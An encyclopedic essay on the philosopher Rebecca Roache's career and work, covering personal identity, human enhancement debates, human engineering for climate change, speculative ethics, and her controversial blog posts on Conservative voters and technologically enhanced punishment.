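# Rebecca Roache: Philosophical Career and Work

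## Education, Oxford research posts and Royal Holloway

Rebecca Roache is a British philosopher and a senior lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London. She works in practical ethics (the ethics of particular decisions and policies), metaphysics and the philosophy of language. Academics know her mainly for her papers on human enhancement, which means improving a person's capacities beyond their normal healthy state. The wider public knows her for a book on swearing and for two controversies, one about punishment and future technology and the other about friendship with Conservative voters. Since 2020 she has also worked as a coach and presented a podcast, *The Academic Imperfectionist*.

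### Leeds, Cambridge and personal identity

All four of Roache's degrees are in philosophy. Royal Holloway lists a BA and an MA from Leeds, then an MPhil and a PhD from Cambridge. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache*, a short biography from her Oxford years, dates them to 1996, 1997, 1999 and 2002. Her doctoral supervisors were Jane Heal, a philosopher of mind and language, and D. H. Mellor, a metaphysician who wrote on time and causation. Roache had already discussed Mellor's work in a 1999 article on how people perceive one event as coming before another.

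Her thesis was on personal identity, the question of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. A popular answer is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The standard difficulty for this answer is fission, a thought experiment in which surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body. Either half is enough to carry on your memories and character, so two people wake up who both remember your childhood. If you are identical with both, then they are identical with each other, which is false because there are two of them. Choosing one over the other looks arbitrary. Yet if you are neither, you have ceased to exist, although you would have survived had only one of the transplants worked.

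Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make the case of fission famous, in which one person divides into two, concluded that what matters in survival is continuity rather than identity, and that the original person is continuous with both of the resulting people. David Lewis replied that two people had existed all along, sharing a body and a mental life until the operation. Roache's "Fission, Cohabitation and the Concern for Future Survival", published in *Analysis* in 2010, discusses Lewis's proposal and its bearing on people's concern for their own futures.

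An older objection to psychological theories of personal identity is that they are circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so memory seems to assume the identity it is supposed to explain. Sydney Shoemaker responded with the notion of quasi-memory. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember having it, somebody did have it (not necessarily them), and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way. Both people who wake after the fission quasi-remember your childhood, whether or not either of them is you, so the theory can use quasi-memory without assuming the answer. Critics doubted whether the notion is coherent, and Roache argued against them in "A Defence of Quasi-Memory".

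Her other paper in *Analysis*, "Bilking the Bilking Argument" (2009), is about the metaphysics of time. The bilking argument is a familiar objection to backward causation. If someone proposes that a later event causes an earlier one, we can wait until the earlier event has happened and then try to prevent the later one. If we succeed, the later event cannot have been the cause.

Roache did not find this kind of work satisfying for long. In *The Academic Imperfectionist origin story*, an undated podcast episode, she recalled that she ended up feeling "a bit jaded". She had made her arguments as compelling as she could but did not know whether their conclusions were right, and she could not see what would ever settle the matter for her. She thought humans might still be arguing about personal identity in 500 years. She also wanted her research to make a certain kind of difference to the world.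 After the PhD she left academia "for a bit", for reasons she described as more complicated than this. She gave no dates, but she was at Oxford by 2006, so the interval cannot have lasted much more than four years.

### The Future of Humanity Institute and after

She returned for a post at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, it brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about the future of civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. The shielding was imperfect at first, and staff sometimes took on less relevant research to cover costs. The institute began with only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first funding came from the philanthropist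 James Martin, whose gift also created the university's James Martin 21st Century School.

The institute's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement, such as improving memory or attention. Enhancement was therefore a main line of work at FHI when Roache arrived. From about 2010 the institute turned towards catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

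FHI shared offices in Littlegate House with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded in 2003 and directed for many years by Julian Savulescu. The two worked together on the Oxford part of ENHANCE. The centre covered all of practical ethics, including medicine, while FHI's topics were usually more futuristic.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates Roache's appointment as a research fellow to 2006. The *BEP Newsletter* (2006), issued that November by the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, another Oxford group under Savulescu, lists her in a weekly reading group on a book manuscript by Parfit, along with Bostrom, Savulescu, S. Matthew Liao and Guy Kahane. She was also due to speak on "Human Nature" in a research seminar on 3 November. That term's programme included Liao, Steve Clarke and Anders Sandberg.

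Most of her later co-authors were thus around her from the start. She wrote a survey of the ethics of enhancement with Bostrom, and a paper on altering human biology to limit climate change with Liao and Sandberg. Clarke and Savulescu worked with her on conservative attitudes to enhancement. Hannah Maslen, another Oxford ethicist, joined her and Sandberg in work on technology and punishment. According to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*, Sandberg started at the Uehiro Centre as an ENHANCE researcher and moved to FHI in 2007. He later wrote FHI's final report.

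Her title was James Martin Research Fellow. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, she researched human nature and the relationship between humans and other species, irrationality in popular thinking about risk, and the role of intuition in philosophical reasoning. She also asked how far human values depend on the sort of biological beings we are, and whether they would change if we did. Like her thesis, that last topic concerns what persists when a person changes a great deal. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Job Announcement* (2007) for another James Martin fellowship offered £25,889 to £31,840 a year, until 30 June 2009, for independent research relevant to the institute's mission, though the terms of her post may have differed.

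Neither Sandberg's report nor Roache's own biographies give the date her fellowship ended, but a photograph in the report shows her at a workshop on global catastrophic risk in 2008. According to the University of Kent's *Rebecca Roache*, a speaker's biography last updated in July 2019, after FHI she held a research fellowship at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics and managed the Oxford Loebel Lectures and Research Programme. A career break of three and a half years interrupted her time at the university.

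The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics describes neuroethics as research on both the brain processes behind moral judgement and the moral questions that neuroscience raises, such as consciousness in vegetative patients or the use of brain stimulation for enhancement. The Loebel programme, which concerned psychiatry, began in 2013 according to Texas A&M International University, so Roache cannot have managed it before then. She was teaching at Royal Holloway by May 2015, when The Independent reported on her there. Neither the University of Kent nor Royal Holloway gives the date of her appointment.

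### Editing, psychiatry and encrypted data

The Loebel programme led to *Psychiatry Reborn* (2020), a collection about the biopsychosocial model. On this model, mental illness has biological, psychological and social causes, and a psychiatrist who attends to only one kind will miss part of the explanation. Roache's author page at Tantor, an audiobook publisher, lists her as co-editor with Savulescu, Will Davies and J. Pierre Loebel, the psychiatrist whose gift had helped to establish the programme.

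In 2013 Roache became an associate editor of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and by 2015 she was one of nine, according to BioEdge's *Journal editor comes under fire*. Sources usually give 2018 as the end of her term, but the University of Kent still listed the role as current in July 2019.

Roache later worked on a project outside medicine. Royal Holloway lists her and the political theorist Jonathan Seglow as co-investigators on research that K. Markantonakis led from 1 July 2020 to 30 June 2023. Her entry does not name the project, but Seglow's lists him as a co-investigator on EXFILES, an EU-funded project on encrypted data. Markantonakis works on information security, so hers was very probably the same project.

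### The 2015 post on Conservative voters

Roache had written for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog since 2007. Her most widely read post there, *If you're a Conservative, I'm not your friend*, appeared the day after the general election of 7 May 2015, which the Conservatives unexpectedly won outright. She wrote that she had gone through her Facebook friends that morning and removed those who "liked" the party or David Cameron.

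In the angry post, Roache first argued that debate has limits, because many British people think it rude to discuss politics, the Conservative press is louder than its critics, and social media users mostly address people who already agree with them. She added that willingness to revise one's politics in the light of argument is itself a liberal ideal, while conservatives have traditionally trusted intuition, or what Edmund Burke called prejudice. She conceded that this was a generalisation. She then made the moral claim that openly supporting a party that takes help from the poor and the sick while rewarding the well-off is "as objectionable as expressing racist, sexist, or homophobic views". In her view, society discourages racism through debate but also by penalising people for expressing racist views, which works on some people whom argument does not reach. She concluded that it is reasonable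 to treat support for the Conservatives in the same way, and to withdraw friendship.

Readers left more than 300 comments. The Independent reported that some critics called for disciplinary action and others asked how she would treat Conservative students. Roache told one commenter that she had not called Conservatives racist, sexist or homophobic, but had claimed that supporting their policies was equally objectionable.

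Four Oxford students, all raised as liberals but since turned conservative, replied on the same blog with *An Open Response to Roache’s Anti-Conservatism* (Miller, Bernstein and colleagues, 2015). They pointed out that most people on either side are stubborn about politics and religion, and that nobody thinks this a reason to end friendships. More damagingly, they asked what is wrong with outright indoctrination, which might succeed even better than ostracism, if ostracism is permissible because it succeeds where reasoning fails.

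The comparison is too quick, because indoctrination is an attempt to take away someone's judgement, while a person who loses a friend over politics keeps theirs and can go on arguing. But the objection does show that the effectiveness of social pressure proves little, since such pressure works for true and false views alike and a Conservative could use it on Roache. Her argument then depends on her claim that supporting the party is as bad as expressing racism, and she gives little support for this in the post. She lists policies she finds abhorrent without considering why someone might vote for them. Miller and colleagues gave examples of such reasons. A voter may oppose higher taxes on the rich in the belief that they would cost poorer workers their jobs, or may dislike the party but think the alternatives worse. Such a voter may be badly mistaken about economics, but the mistake need not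 involve contempt for anyone, and contempt is a large part of what makes racism objectionable. Roache did not present the post as a settled position. She wrote that she was tired of reasoned debate, "at least for a day or two".

### Coaching and *The Academic Imperfectionist*

By early 2020 Roache was a senior lecturer and had spent her whole academic career aiming for a full professorship. In the origin-story episode, she explained why she stopped. Her picture of a professor's life, with its intellectual adventure and quiet, handsome study, had hardly changed since she was a postgraduate, and she came to see it as a fantasy. The quiet would not even suit her, because she works best in noisy cafés and tends to fall asleep in silence. She still wanted to develop, but doubted that she wanted to be a professor. She decided not to apply for promotion again, "for a while, anyway".

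A training day for mentors gave Roache the idea of coaching as an alternative. Coaches help people to think clearly, and philosophers have practice at spotting hidden premises, double standards and judgements that look rational but are mainly emotional. When the pandemic stopped the courses she had been considering, she offered strangers and acquaintances three free online sessions each, and soon passed 100 hours of coaching. Clients kept bringing her the same troubles, often believing that nobody else had them. Because she disliked selling, she started the podcast as an advertisement, and it became a project in its own right.

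It also gave her a new use for the questions that had once left her jaded. She now thinks a philosophical idea can help people whether or not it is true. One episode draws on Parfit's view of persons to encourage people to be kind to themselves. Another uses Socrates's claim that weakness of will does not exist to ease the guilt of people who think they are weak-willed. Roache is not confident that either doctrine is true. She thinks there probably is a truth about such matters, but has little hope of finding it.

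In the Socratic case, this can be more than comforting self-deception. The reproach "you are weak-willed" assumes that people knowingly act against their better judgement. Anyone who learns that this assumption is open to dispute has a reason to take the reproach less seriously, even if Socrates was wrong. Parfit's view is more awkward. If the person who failed last year is only loosely connected with me, I may find it easier to forgive them, but also easier to disown their promises. A listener who adopts the idea for its benefits has to decide how far to follow it.

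Roache has kept her academic post alongside the coaching. Royal Holloway's *Rebecca Roache* lists her as Senior Lecturer in Philosophy in the Department of Politics, International Relations and Philosophy. She is also an informal visitor at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which succeeded the centre she worked next to when she began her Oxford career.

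## Human enhancement: the arguments with Bostrom and others

"Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement" (2008), a survey Roache wrote with Nick Bostrom while at FHI, begins with the problem of distinguishing enhancement from therapy. The distinction seems important because most people approve of medicine, while many are uneasy about enhancement. Therapy is usually understood as repairing something that has gone wrong, and enhancement as going further. Bostrom and Roache gave six reasons to doubt that this distinction matters much morally.

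### Therapy and enhancement

One reason is that ordinary medicine already does much besides curing disease. Doctors deliver babies, prescribe contraceptives and perform cosmetic surgery. Outside medicine, people drink coffee to stay alert, and few think this needs a special justification. Prevention is also hard to classify. A vaccine protects a healthy person from illness, so we could call it early therapy or an improvement to the immune system.

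Another question is what counts as normal. Suppose we measure cognitive capacity in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average (15 points on most IQ scales). A gifted woman starts two standard deviations above the average, at 130. A neurological disease lowers her score to 115, still above most people's. If doctors cure her, she returns to 130, and this is therapy. Another woman has no disease, but her natural capacity is two standard deviations below the average, at 70. A drug that raises her score to 85 is an enhancement. Both women gain 15 points, but the "enhanced" woman still has less capacity than the first woman had when she was ill. Calling a score of 70 a disorder would only put the boundary between therapy and enhancement at an arbitrary point on a smooth curve.

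Capacities also change over a single life. If an 80-year-old regains the eyesight and stamina they had at 20, the treatment restores something they lost, but it also makes them very unusual for their age. It is also unclear how far inside the body an intervention must be to count as enhancement. Laser surgery corrects poor vision, but so do glasses, and a computer that enlarges its text has much the same effect. If all of these count, every useful tool is an enhancement, and if only some do, we need a principle for choosing between them. Even a precise definition would not explain why enhancement should have a different moral status from other ways of achieving the same result.

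These problems are more serious for bioconservatives than for transhumanists. Transhumanists want to develop and offer enhancements for the same reasons as medical treatments, so they can leave the boundary between therapy and enhancement vague. For any intervention, they ask whether it is safe and whether it makes someone's life better. Bioconservatives accept therapy but oppose enhancement, or think it much harder to justify, so they need the boundary and a reason why crossing it matters. Bostrom and Roache therefore put the burden on them.

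A bioconservative could fairly answer the puzzles about vaccines and glasses by pointing out that useful distinctions are often vague. The difference between a child and an adult matters, for example, even though nobody can name the day on which one becomes the other. But this answer does not help with the two women, because their cases are not borderline. One clearly receives therapy and the other clearly receives an enhancement, yet the second seems to have at least as good a claim to help.

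### Longer lives

Slowing ageing is a natural test case, since it would both prevent disease and take people past the normal human lifespan. The chapter gave estimates, as of 2008, that curing heart disease would raise life expectancy by about seven years and curing cancer by about three. An old person who escapes one fatal illness is soon at risk of another, so extending life much further would require treating ageing itself.

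The best-known argument that such lives would not be worth having is Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a character who has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Williams distinguished desires that matter only on the assumption that we will be alive, such as the desire for food, from desires that give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called the second kind categorical desires.

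His next premise is that a person with a settled character has a limited supply of categorical desires, which an endless life would eventually use up. The person would then, reasonably, become bored. They could escape boredom by acquiring a new character with new desires. But Williams held that I can hope for a future only if the person living it is me and their life is suitably connected with the aims I have now. A series of new characters would fail at least one of these conditions. So an immortal life would be either meaningless or not one that I have reason to want.

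One reply is that this argument is about living for ever, which no treatment for ageing can offer. If people would get bored only after three centuries, boredom is no objection to living to 150, and anyone who had had enough of life could stop taking the treatment. This is a good defence of life extension, but it does not address the premise about identity.

The other reply is that people gain new desires as old ones fade. This happens throughout an ordinary life, and nobody concludes that a woman of 70 has replaced the girl of seven. I think this half succeeds against the identity premise. Gradual change can preserve the overlapping chains of memory and intention that Roache studied in her doctoral thesis, so the person at the end of a thousand years may well be me. Williams's other condition is harder to satisfy, because even with an unbroken chain, that person's life could contain nothing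 I now care about. Perhaps I have little reason today to want to live in that distant century, but at every point along the way I would have plenty of reason to want the next ten years, and nobody needs more reason than that to go on living.

### Mood, cognition and reproduction

The chapter also covers mood, cognition and reproduction, where Bostrom and Roache were again more sympathetic to enhancement than its critics are. A common worry about mood enhancement is that someone who is cheerful because of a drug may seem not to be really themselves. Yet some people who take antidepressants say they feel like themselves for the first time in years. Authenticity therefore doesn't count for or against such drugs in general, unless we assume that the undrugged personality is always the real one.

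The main question about cognitive enhancement is who benefits. Some advantages are positional, which means they are valuable only if other people lack them. Height is largely positional, because nobody would stand out if everyone grew by ten centimetres. A better memory may also help someone beat a rival to a job, but it would be useful even on a desert island, and people benefit from what their clever colleagues discover. The objection that enhancement leads to a pointless race is therefore much weaker against cognitive enhancement than against treatments to make children taller.

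Reproduction also raises the issue of consent. Julian Savulescu has argued that prospective parents should select the child who can expect the best life out of those they could have. Jürgen Habermas objected that someone whose genes another person has chosen cannot see themselves as the sole author of their life. But no child chooses their own genes, and a child whose genes were left to chance is no freer than one whose parents selected the embryo. Habermas's objection is stronger when parents select for a particular career or talent than when they select for health or general abilities, which are useful in almost any life.

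Bostrom and Roache discussed the regulation of enhancement in "Smart Policy", published in 2011 in a collection that Savulescu co-edited. Medicines regulators assess a drug as a treatment for a disease. A company whose drug improves memory in healthy people must therefore find a disease for it to treat, and researchers have little incentive to study its effects on anyone else. Bostrom and Roache wanted regulators and funding bodies to recognise enhancement as a legitimate aim. They also wanted public money for research, including on cheap measures such as better nutrition. Iodine deficiency in early life, for example, lowers intelligence, and adding iodine to salt costs very little. It is hard to say whether this is enhancement or the prevention of a deficiency, but on their view the classification should not affect whether a government pays for it.

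### Taking bioconservatives seriously

These arguments assume that the two sides can compare benefits and harms, but many bioconservatives have a different concern. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that people cannot put into words. Roache and Steve Clarke replied in a 2009 paper on "the wisdom of reflecting on repugnance". They accepted that intuitions are often reliable, but argued that they are also subject to known biases, and that people who refuse to examine theirs cannot expect others to defer to them in making policy. *The ethics of human enhancement*, a survey of the debate, notes that Roache and Clarke reserved the word "bioconservative" for people who think enhancement would undermine something intrinsically valuable about being human. They called people who worry about its likely consequences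 "biomoderates".

In *Enhancing Conservatism* (2016), Roache and Savulescu try to identify bioconservatives' underlying values. The chapter came out a year after Roache's blog post about Conservative voters and repeats the post's generalisation that conservatives rely on intuition more than liberals do. But its purpose is almost the opposite of the post's, since Roache and Savulescu criticise bioliberals, who would ban a technology only if it is harmful or unfair, as too dismissive of conservative values, and look for common ground.

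Roache and Savulescu begin by offering bioconservatives an argument from Edmund Burke. Traditions contain the accumulated wisdom of many generations, which probably exceeds that of any present-day reformer, so we should be slow to overturn them. Roache and Savulescu agree that caution is sensible, and cite consumerism and impossible standards of beauty as evidence that current values can be poor guides. But they deny that tradition clearly opposes enhancement, because our ancestors also admired intelligence and strength, and disagreed with one another about much else. They suggest that people who thoughtfully permit enhancement might be adding to that accumulated wisdom.

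Intuition cannot settle what tradition requires either, because intuitions differ between people and may change over time. Roache and Savulescu give the example of Raymond Vande Wiele, a doctor who opposed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but who was co-directing an IVF clinic by 1983. They conclude that repeated exposure would probably make people more comfortable with enhancement even if it were wrong.

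That conclusion creates a difficulty for a 2012 paper in which Roache and Clarke argued that liberal governments could use this tendency to introduce new technologies in a way that wins over conservatives who at first object. If familiarity leads people to accept good and bad practices alike, their acceptance does not show that the government was right. Roache's critics had made a similar point about ostracising Conservative voters. Gradual introduction is easier to defend as a way of giving people time to notice problems, if the government is willing to stop.

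The most original part of *Enhancing Conservatism* is a thought experiment. Francis Fukuyama used the name "factor X" for the essential human quality that he thought deserves respect, though he could not define it. Roache and Savulescu define it as the qualities that bioconservatives say enhancement threatens: wisdom, dignity, humility, an appreciation of life as a gift, and what Michael Sandel called "openness to the unbidden" (parents' readiness to accept children as they come). They then ask whether bioconservatives could still object to a technology that increased factor X, since anyone who used it would become just the sort of person bioconservatives admire.

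Roache and Savulescu consider two reasons bioconservatives might object to enhancing factor X. The first is that any enhancement might dehumanise people, so that others no longer recognise them as fully human or give them full moral status. It is hard to see why more wisdom and humility would have this effect. Greater intelligence might tempt the enhanced to claim a higher status than everyone else, but humble people would be the least likely to do so. The second is that people might end up with too much factor X. A parent with unlimited openness to the unbidden, for example, might not bother to treat a sick child. This is a real danger, but it comes from excessive enhancement rather than enhancement itself, and a bioliberal would worry about it too.

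The chapter ends with John Stuart Mill's defence of originality, which bioconservatives might draw on for support. Mill thought societies need eccentric people because they discover better ways to live, and there might be fewer such people if everyone enhanced themselves towards one ideal. A liberal could share this objection, though it applies to any popular ideal, including those that schools and churches promote.

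Sandel has a better answer than either of the first two. He objects to enhancement partly because it reflects a drive to master nature and remake it to suit ourselves, and using technology to make people grateful for what they did not choose is a strange way to show that gratitude. Even so, the people treated would have the attitude he values. If he still rejected the treatment, he would be objecting only to the decision to use it, and it is not obvious that this one act of mastery outweighs the lifelong humility it would produce.

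### Human engineering and climate change

Roache's most notorious work on changing human beings is *Human Engineering and Climate Change* (Liao, Sandberg and Roache, 2012), which proposed that biomedical changes to people might help limit global warming. This aim had little to do with making their lives better in the usual sense. Liao, Sandberg and Roache recommended considering such changes alongside other solutions, but did not recommend adopting any of them. They specified that human engineering would be voluntary, though governments might encourage it with tax breaks or sponsored health care.

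Their mildest suggestion was a patch, like a nicotine patch, that would make its wearer slightly intolerant to red meat by priming the immune system against cattle proteins. They cited a United Nations estimate that livestock produce 18% of greenhouse gas emissions. The patch would help the many people who want to eat less meat but lack the willpower.

The suggestion that drew the most attention was to make people smaller. Smaller bodies need less food and cloth, and cars use less fuel to carry them. Parents could select embryos likely to grow into shorter adults, or doctors could use hormones to stop children's growth earlier. More speculatively, drugs could reduce size at birth. Liao and colleagues calculated that if the average American were 15 cm shorter, men would weigh 23% less and women 25% less, and their resting energy needs would fall by 15% and 18% respectively.

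The calculation assumes that weight varies with the cube of height, as it would if short people had the same proportions as tall ones. Adult weight varies more closely with the square of height, which is why the body mass index divides weight by height squared. On that basis, the weight loss would be about 16% for men and 18% for women. The paper does not convert the weight loss into emissions, and a shorter person may heat the same house and take the same flights.

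Two further proposals were less direct. One was to lower birth rates through cognitive enhancement. The paper cites evidence that women's access to education is associated with lower birth rates, and that American women with low cognitive ability are more likely to have children before 18. The other was to make people more altruistic and empathetic with drugs such as oxytocin, a hormone that had made experimental subjects more generous to strangers. The authors acknowledge that people given oxytocin were also slower to withdraw their trust after learning that others had abused it.

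Their main argument compares human engineering with geoengineering. Experts take geoengineering seriously, including schemes such as mirrors in space, because changes in behaviour and carbon taxes do not seem to be enough. Human engineering looks less risky, since it relies on techniques that doctors already use and affects one person at a time. It could also make the other solutions work better and might even increase freedom. For example, if each family had a fixed allowance of emissions, some could choose three small children rather than two large ones.

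The paper drew fierce public criticism. Slate's *What if genetic engineering could stop climate change* (2012) reported that the environmentalist Bill McKibben called its proposals the worst climate solutions of all time, and that others accused the philosophers of eugenics. A writer in The Conversation compared the paper to Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, but said the philosophers seemed serious. Sandberg admitted he had felt he was "to some extent trolling". According to Slate, Roache replied that human engineering should be rejected only if it proves impossible or its costs exceed its benefits, not because it seems unappealing at first glance.

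Philosophers raised more specific objections. The journal published at least eight commentaries with the paper, including Hiller's "The Best Incentives in Combating Climate Change" (2012) and Greg Bognar's "When Philosophers Shoot Themselves in the Leg". Another response, "Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas", objects to the condition that nobody be forced to take part. It considers a situation in which everyone benefits if enough people cooperate, but each cooperator must make a sacrifice. If enough people volunteer for modification, they unjustly bear the whole burden while everyone else enjoys the result. If too few volunteer, their sacrifice achieves nothing. Only compulsion, which the original paper rules out, avoids both outcomes.

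This dilemma is weaker than it looks. The harm from emissions depends on their amount, so even a few volunteers would achieve a little. And if tax breaks compensate the volunteers, all taxpayers share the cost. But the incentives create another problem, because poor families would find them hardest to refuse. Liao and colleagues considered this and suggested withholding the incentive from anyone who would end up disablingly short. That would protect people who are already small, but not poor families of average height who make their children smaller for the money.

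Those children would not have volunteered either. The authors replied that parents may have a right to choose even a controversial modification if it promotes the child's well-being overall and there is no better alternative. But they acknowledged that tall people tend to do better at work and in attracting partners. Since much of this advantage comes from being taller than others, a whole generation could become shorter and lose little, while the first few children made shorter would lose a good deal. *On the limited appeal of human engineering* (2014) added that every method of reducing height seems to have highly undesirable consequences, and that we cannot decide how to weigh them by appealing only to the aim of limiting climate change.

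Fanciullo, in *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, accepted the paper's conclusion but thought the paper had left out the best argument for it. Behavioural changes and carbon taxes are inadequate mainly because people are unwilling to adopt enough of them, since a high-emitting life is in their own interest. Enhancements that people wanted for their own sake, and that also cut emissions, would avoid this problem. On this argument, the meat patch and cognitive enhancement are the promising proposals, since some people would want them anyway, and making children smaller is the weakest.

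## Judging technologies that do not yet exist

Several of the enhancements Roache wrote about depended on technology that nobody had built, and some philosophers thought ethicists should wait to discuss such technology until it was closer to existing. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann made this complaint in *If and Then* (2007), an article on the ethics of nanotechnology. Roache answered him a year later in the same journal, *NanoEthics*.

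### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann objects when a conditional claim about a future technology turns into a claim about what people must do now. He finds nothing wrong with saying that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But he thinks this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality soon is complicit in murder. The "if" is gone, and people are now obliged to support the research because of a remote possibility. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and then how to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

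He objects to debates about unlimited lifespans or direct links between minds and machines, which would need major scientific breakthroughs. He does not object to ethicists studying cosmetic surgery or Viagra, because those already exist. He argues that the speculative debates use up scarce ethical attention, distract from technologies that are already changing people's lives, and mislead the public by presenting philosophical thought experiments as forecasts.

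Finally, he complains that some of the questions are unintelligible. We need some standard to judge a future in which human beings have changed profoundly. The idea of a fixed human nature is historically implausible, and today's values may mean little to the people living then. Imposing those values anyway would be paternalistic, but leaving the matter to future people would mean giving up on judging it ourselves.

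Roache's reply, "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008), mainly addresses the concern about wasted attention. She begins with the role of philosophical thought experiments, which are often far less realistic than anything in nanotechnology. She then argues that banning unduly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. She adds that a ban would rule out some of our most important ethical projects, because an unlikely outcome can still be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

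This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the harm of an outcome by its probability. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, ten times that of an accident certain to kill 100. Roache used this point against John Weckert and James Moor, who favoured a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to "credible" threats. Their version excludes some unlikely disasters that would warrant preparation under cost-benefit analysis, even though people usually adopt the precautionary principle to be more careful than such analysis requires.

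She therefore calls speculation a "red herring". She thinks ethicists should ask what is most valuable, and that whether an issue is current or likely to arise matters only to the extent that it affects the answer.

Roache sets aside two of Nordmann's complaints, that speculation makes remote scenarios look more probable than they are and that it raises unintelligible questions. She says that neither is by itself a compelling case against speculation, and that the unintelligibility problem arguably does not exist, though she does not have space to explain why. The complaint about probability deserved more attention, because her own argument relies on probabilities. If vivid discussion leads people to put a risk at one in a thousand when it is one in a hundred thousand, they will overestimate its expected harm a hundredfold. Roache knew that such estimates are unreliable, and notes that people's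 judgements of likelihood depend partly on how desirable, familiar or controllable an outcome seems.

Nordmann and Rip cited her paper in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009) and replied that early reflection takes attention away from other issues. They said ethicists were worrying about devices that read thoughts while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and personalities. King, Whitaker and Jones argued in *Speculative Ethics* that because famine and exploitation are happening now, philosophers who work on imaginary problems are distributing a scarce resource unjustly.

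This objection is compatible with Roache's criterion. If deep-brain stimulation matters more than thought-reading, then ethicists who want to maximise value should study deep-brain stimulation. The remaining dispute is about how well nearness and likelihood indicate what is worth studying, and one of King and colleagues' own examples helps Roache. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US genome institute, predicted that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs on the basis of patients' genes. His forecast was much too optimistic, but the Human Genome Project had spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues accept that this helped people to prepare suitable guidelines and laws. This preparation concerned fairly modest developments, such as genetic testing by employers and insurers.

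### Four ways to make a sentence worse

Roache's most controversial use of speculation came in August 2013. A court had just sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to life in prison, with a minimum of thirty years, for murdering him. In *Enhanced punishment*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Roache (2013) called the sentences "almost laughably inadequate" and asked how technology might make such punishments more severe. She rejected the death penalty and assumed that retributive punishment was appropriate, meaning punishment justified because the offender deserves a deprivation proportional to the crime.

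Roache wrongly wrote in the post that thirty years was the most severe punishment available in the UK. Judges can already impose a harsher sentence without any new technology, a whole life order, which allows no chance of parole. She acknowledged this after a commenter corrected a related mistake by pointing out that the couple would be eligible for parole after thirty years but might not get it.

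Her first possibility was to extend prisoners' lives. She cited the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, whom Nordmann had also discussed and who believed that the first person to live to 1,000 has already been born. If treatments for ageing worked, a life sentence could last several hundred years. Roache admitted this would be expensive, but suggested that longer working lives in the rest of the population could help pay for it.

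Mind uploading, the hypothetical scanning of a brain so that its processes can run on a computer, would be much cheaper. A fast enough computer could speed those processes up. Roache took the idea from Bostrom, who uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind like a human one that runs vastly faster. At a million times normal speed, an uploaded prisoner would live through a thousand years in about 8 hours 46 minutes, which Bostrom rounds to eight and a half hours, and a thirty-year sentence in about 16 minutes. Roache added that a few more hours could provide several centuries of rehabilitation, so that a criminal might serve a millennium of hard labour "between sunrise and sunset".

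She immediately raised a difficulty familiar from her thesis. Scanning might transfer the prisoner to the computer, kill them, or merely copy their brain activity. She had "serious doubts" that philosophers would ever settle this well enough to make uploading a practicable punishment. The problem is especially serious for a retributivist, because if the upload is only a copy, it would serve a thousand years for a crime somebody else committed, while the murderer would be either dead or still alive and unpunished.

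A third option was to alter prisoners' perception of time. Roache cited experiments in which time seemed to pass more slowly for people who were afraid, and others on the effects of psychoactive drugs, meditation and lowered body temperature. Prisons for the worst offenders could use such findings to make sentences pass "as slowly and monotonously as possible". The fourth was to replace prison officers with robots. Human officers need prisoners to be fairly content, because discontented prisoners are dangerous to manage. Robots would remove this limit on how unpleasant a prison could be.

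The robot officers and Bostrom's speed superintelligence are the only AI in the post. Roache said that self-driving cars and other machines put robot officers "within the bounds of possibility", but did not discuss how they would make decisions or who would be responsible for them.

### Is there room between prison and torture?

Owen Schaefer, one of the first to comment, argued that the proposals were likely to be either too kind or too cruel. Most prisoners want to go on living, so extending their lives might benefit them. Manipulating their experience could make them miserable, but if it made their lives not worth living, it would be psychological torture. And a state willing to torture people could do so more cheaply with beatings and isolation.

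Roache replied that the boundary between severe punishment and torture needed to be examined, which she had not attempted. She did not condone making prisoners' lives not worth living, but said that for a retributive punishment to be fitting, the benefit of living in prison "should not be significantly greater than death". Together, these remarks imply that the prisoner's life must be only just worth living. She conceded that working out how to achieve this would be difficult.

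David Wallace asked why technology was relevant. He argued that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, and that Britain doesn't use them because it holds that the state should not inflict such suffering even on people who have inflicted it on others. Accepting that principle means giving up the idea that punishment must match the suffering the crime caused, while a state that rejected it could use the existing methods without any new technology. He also doubted that concern for staff keeps prisons humane, since many prisons with human staff have been cruel.

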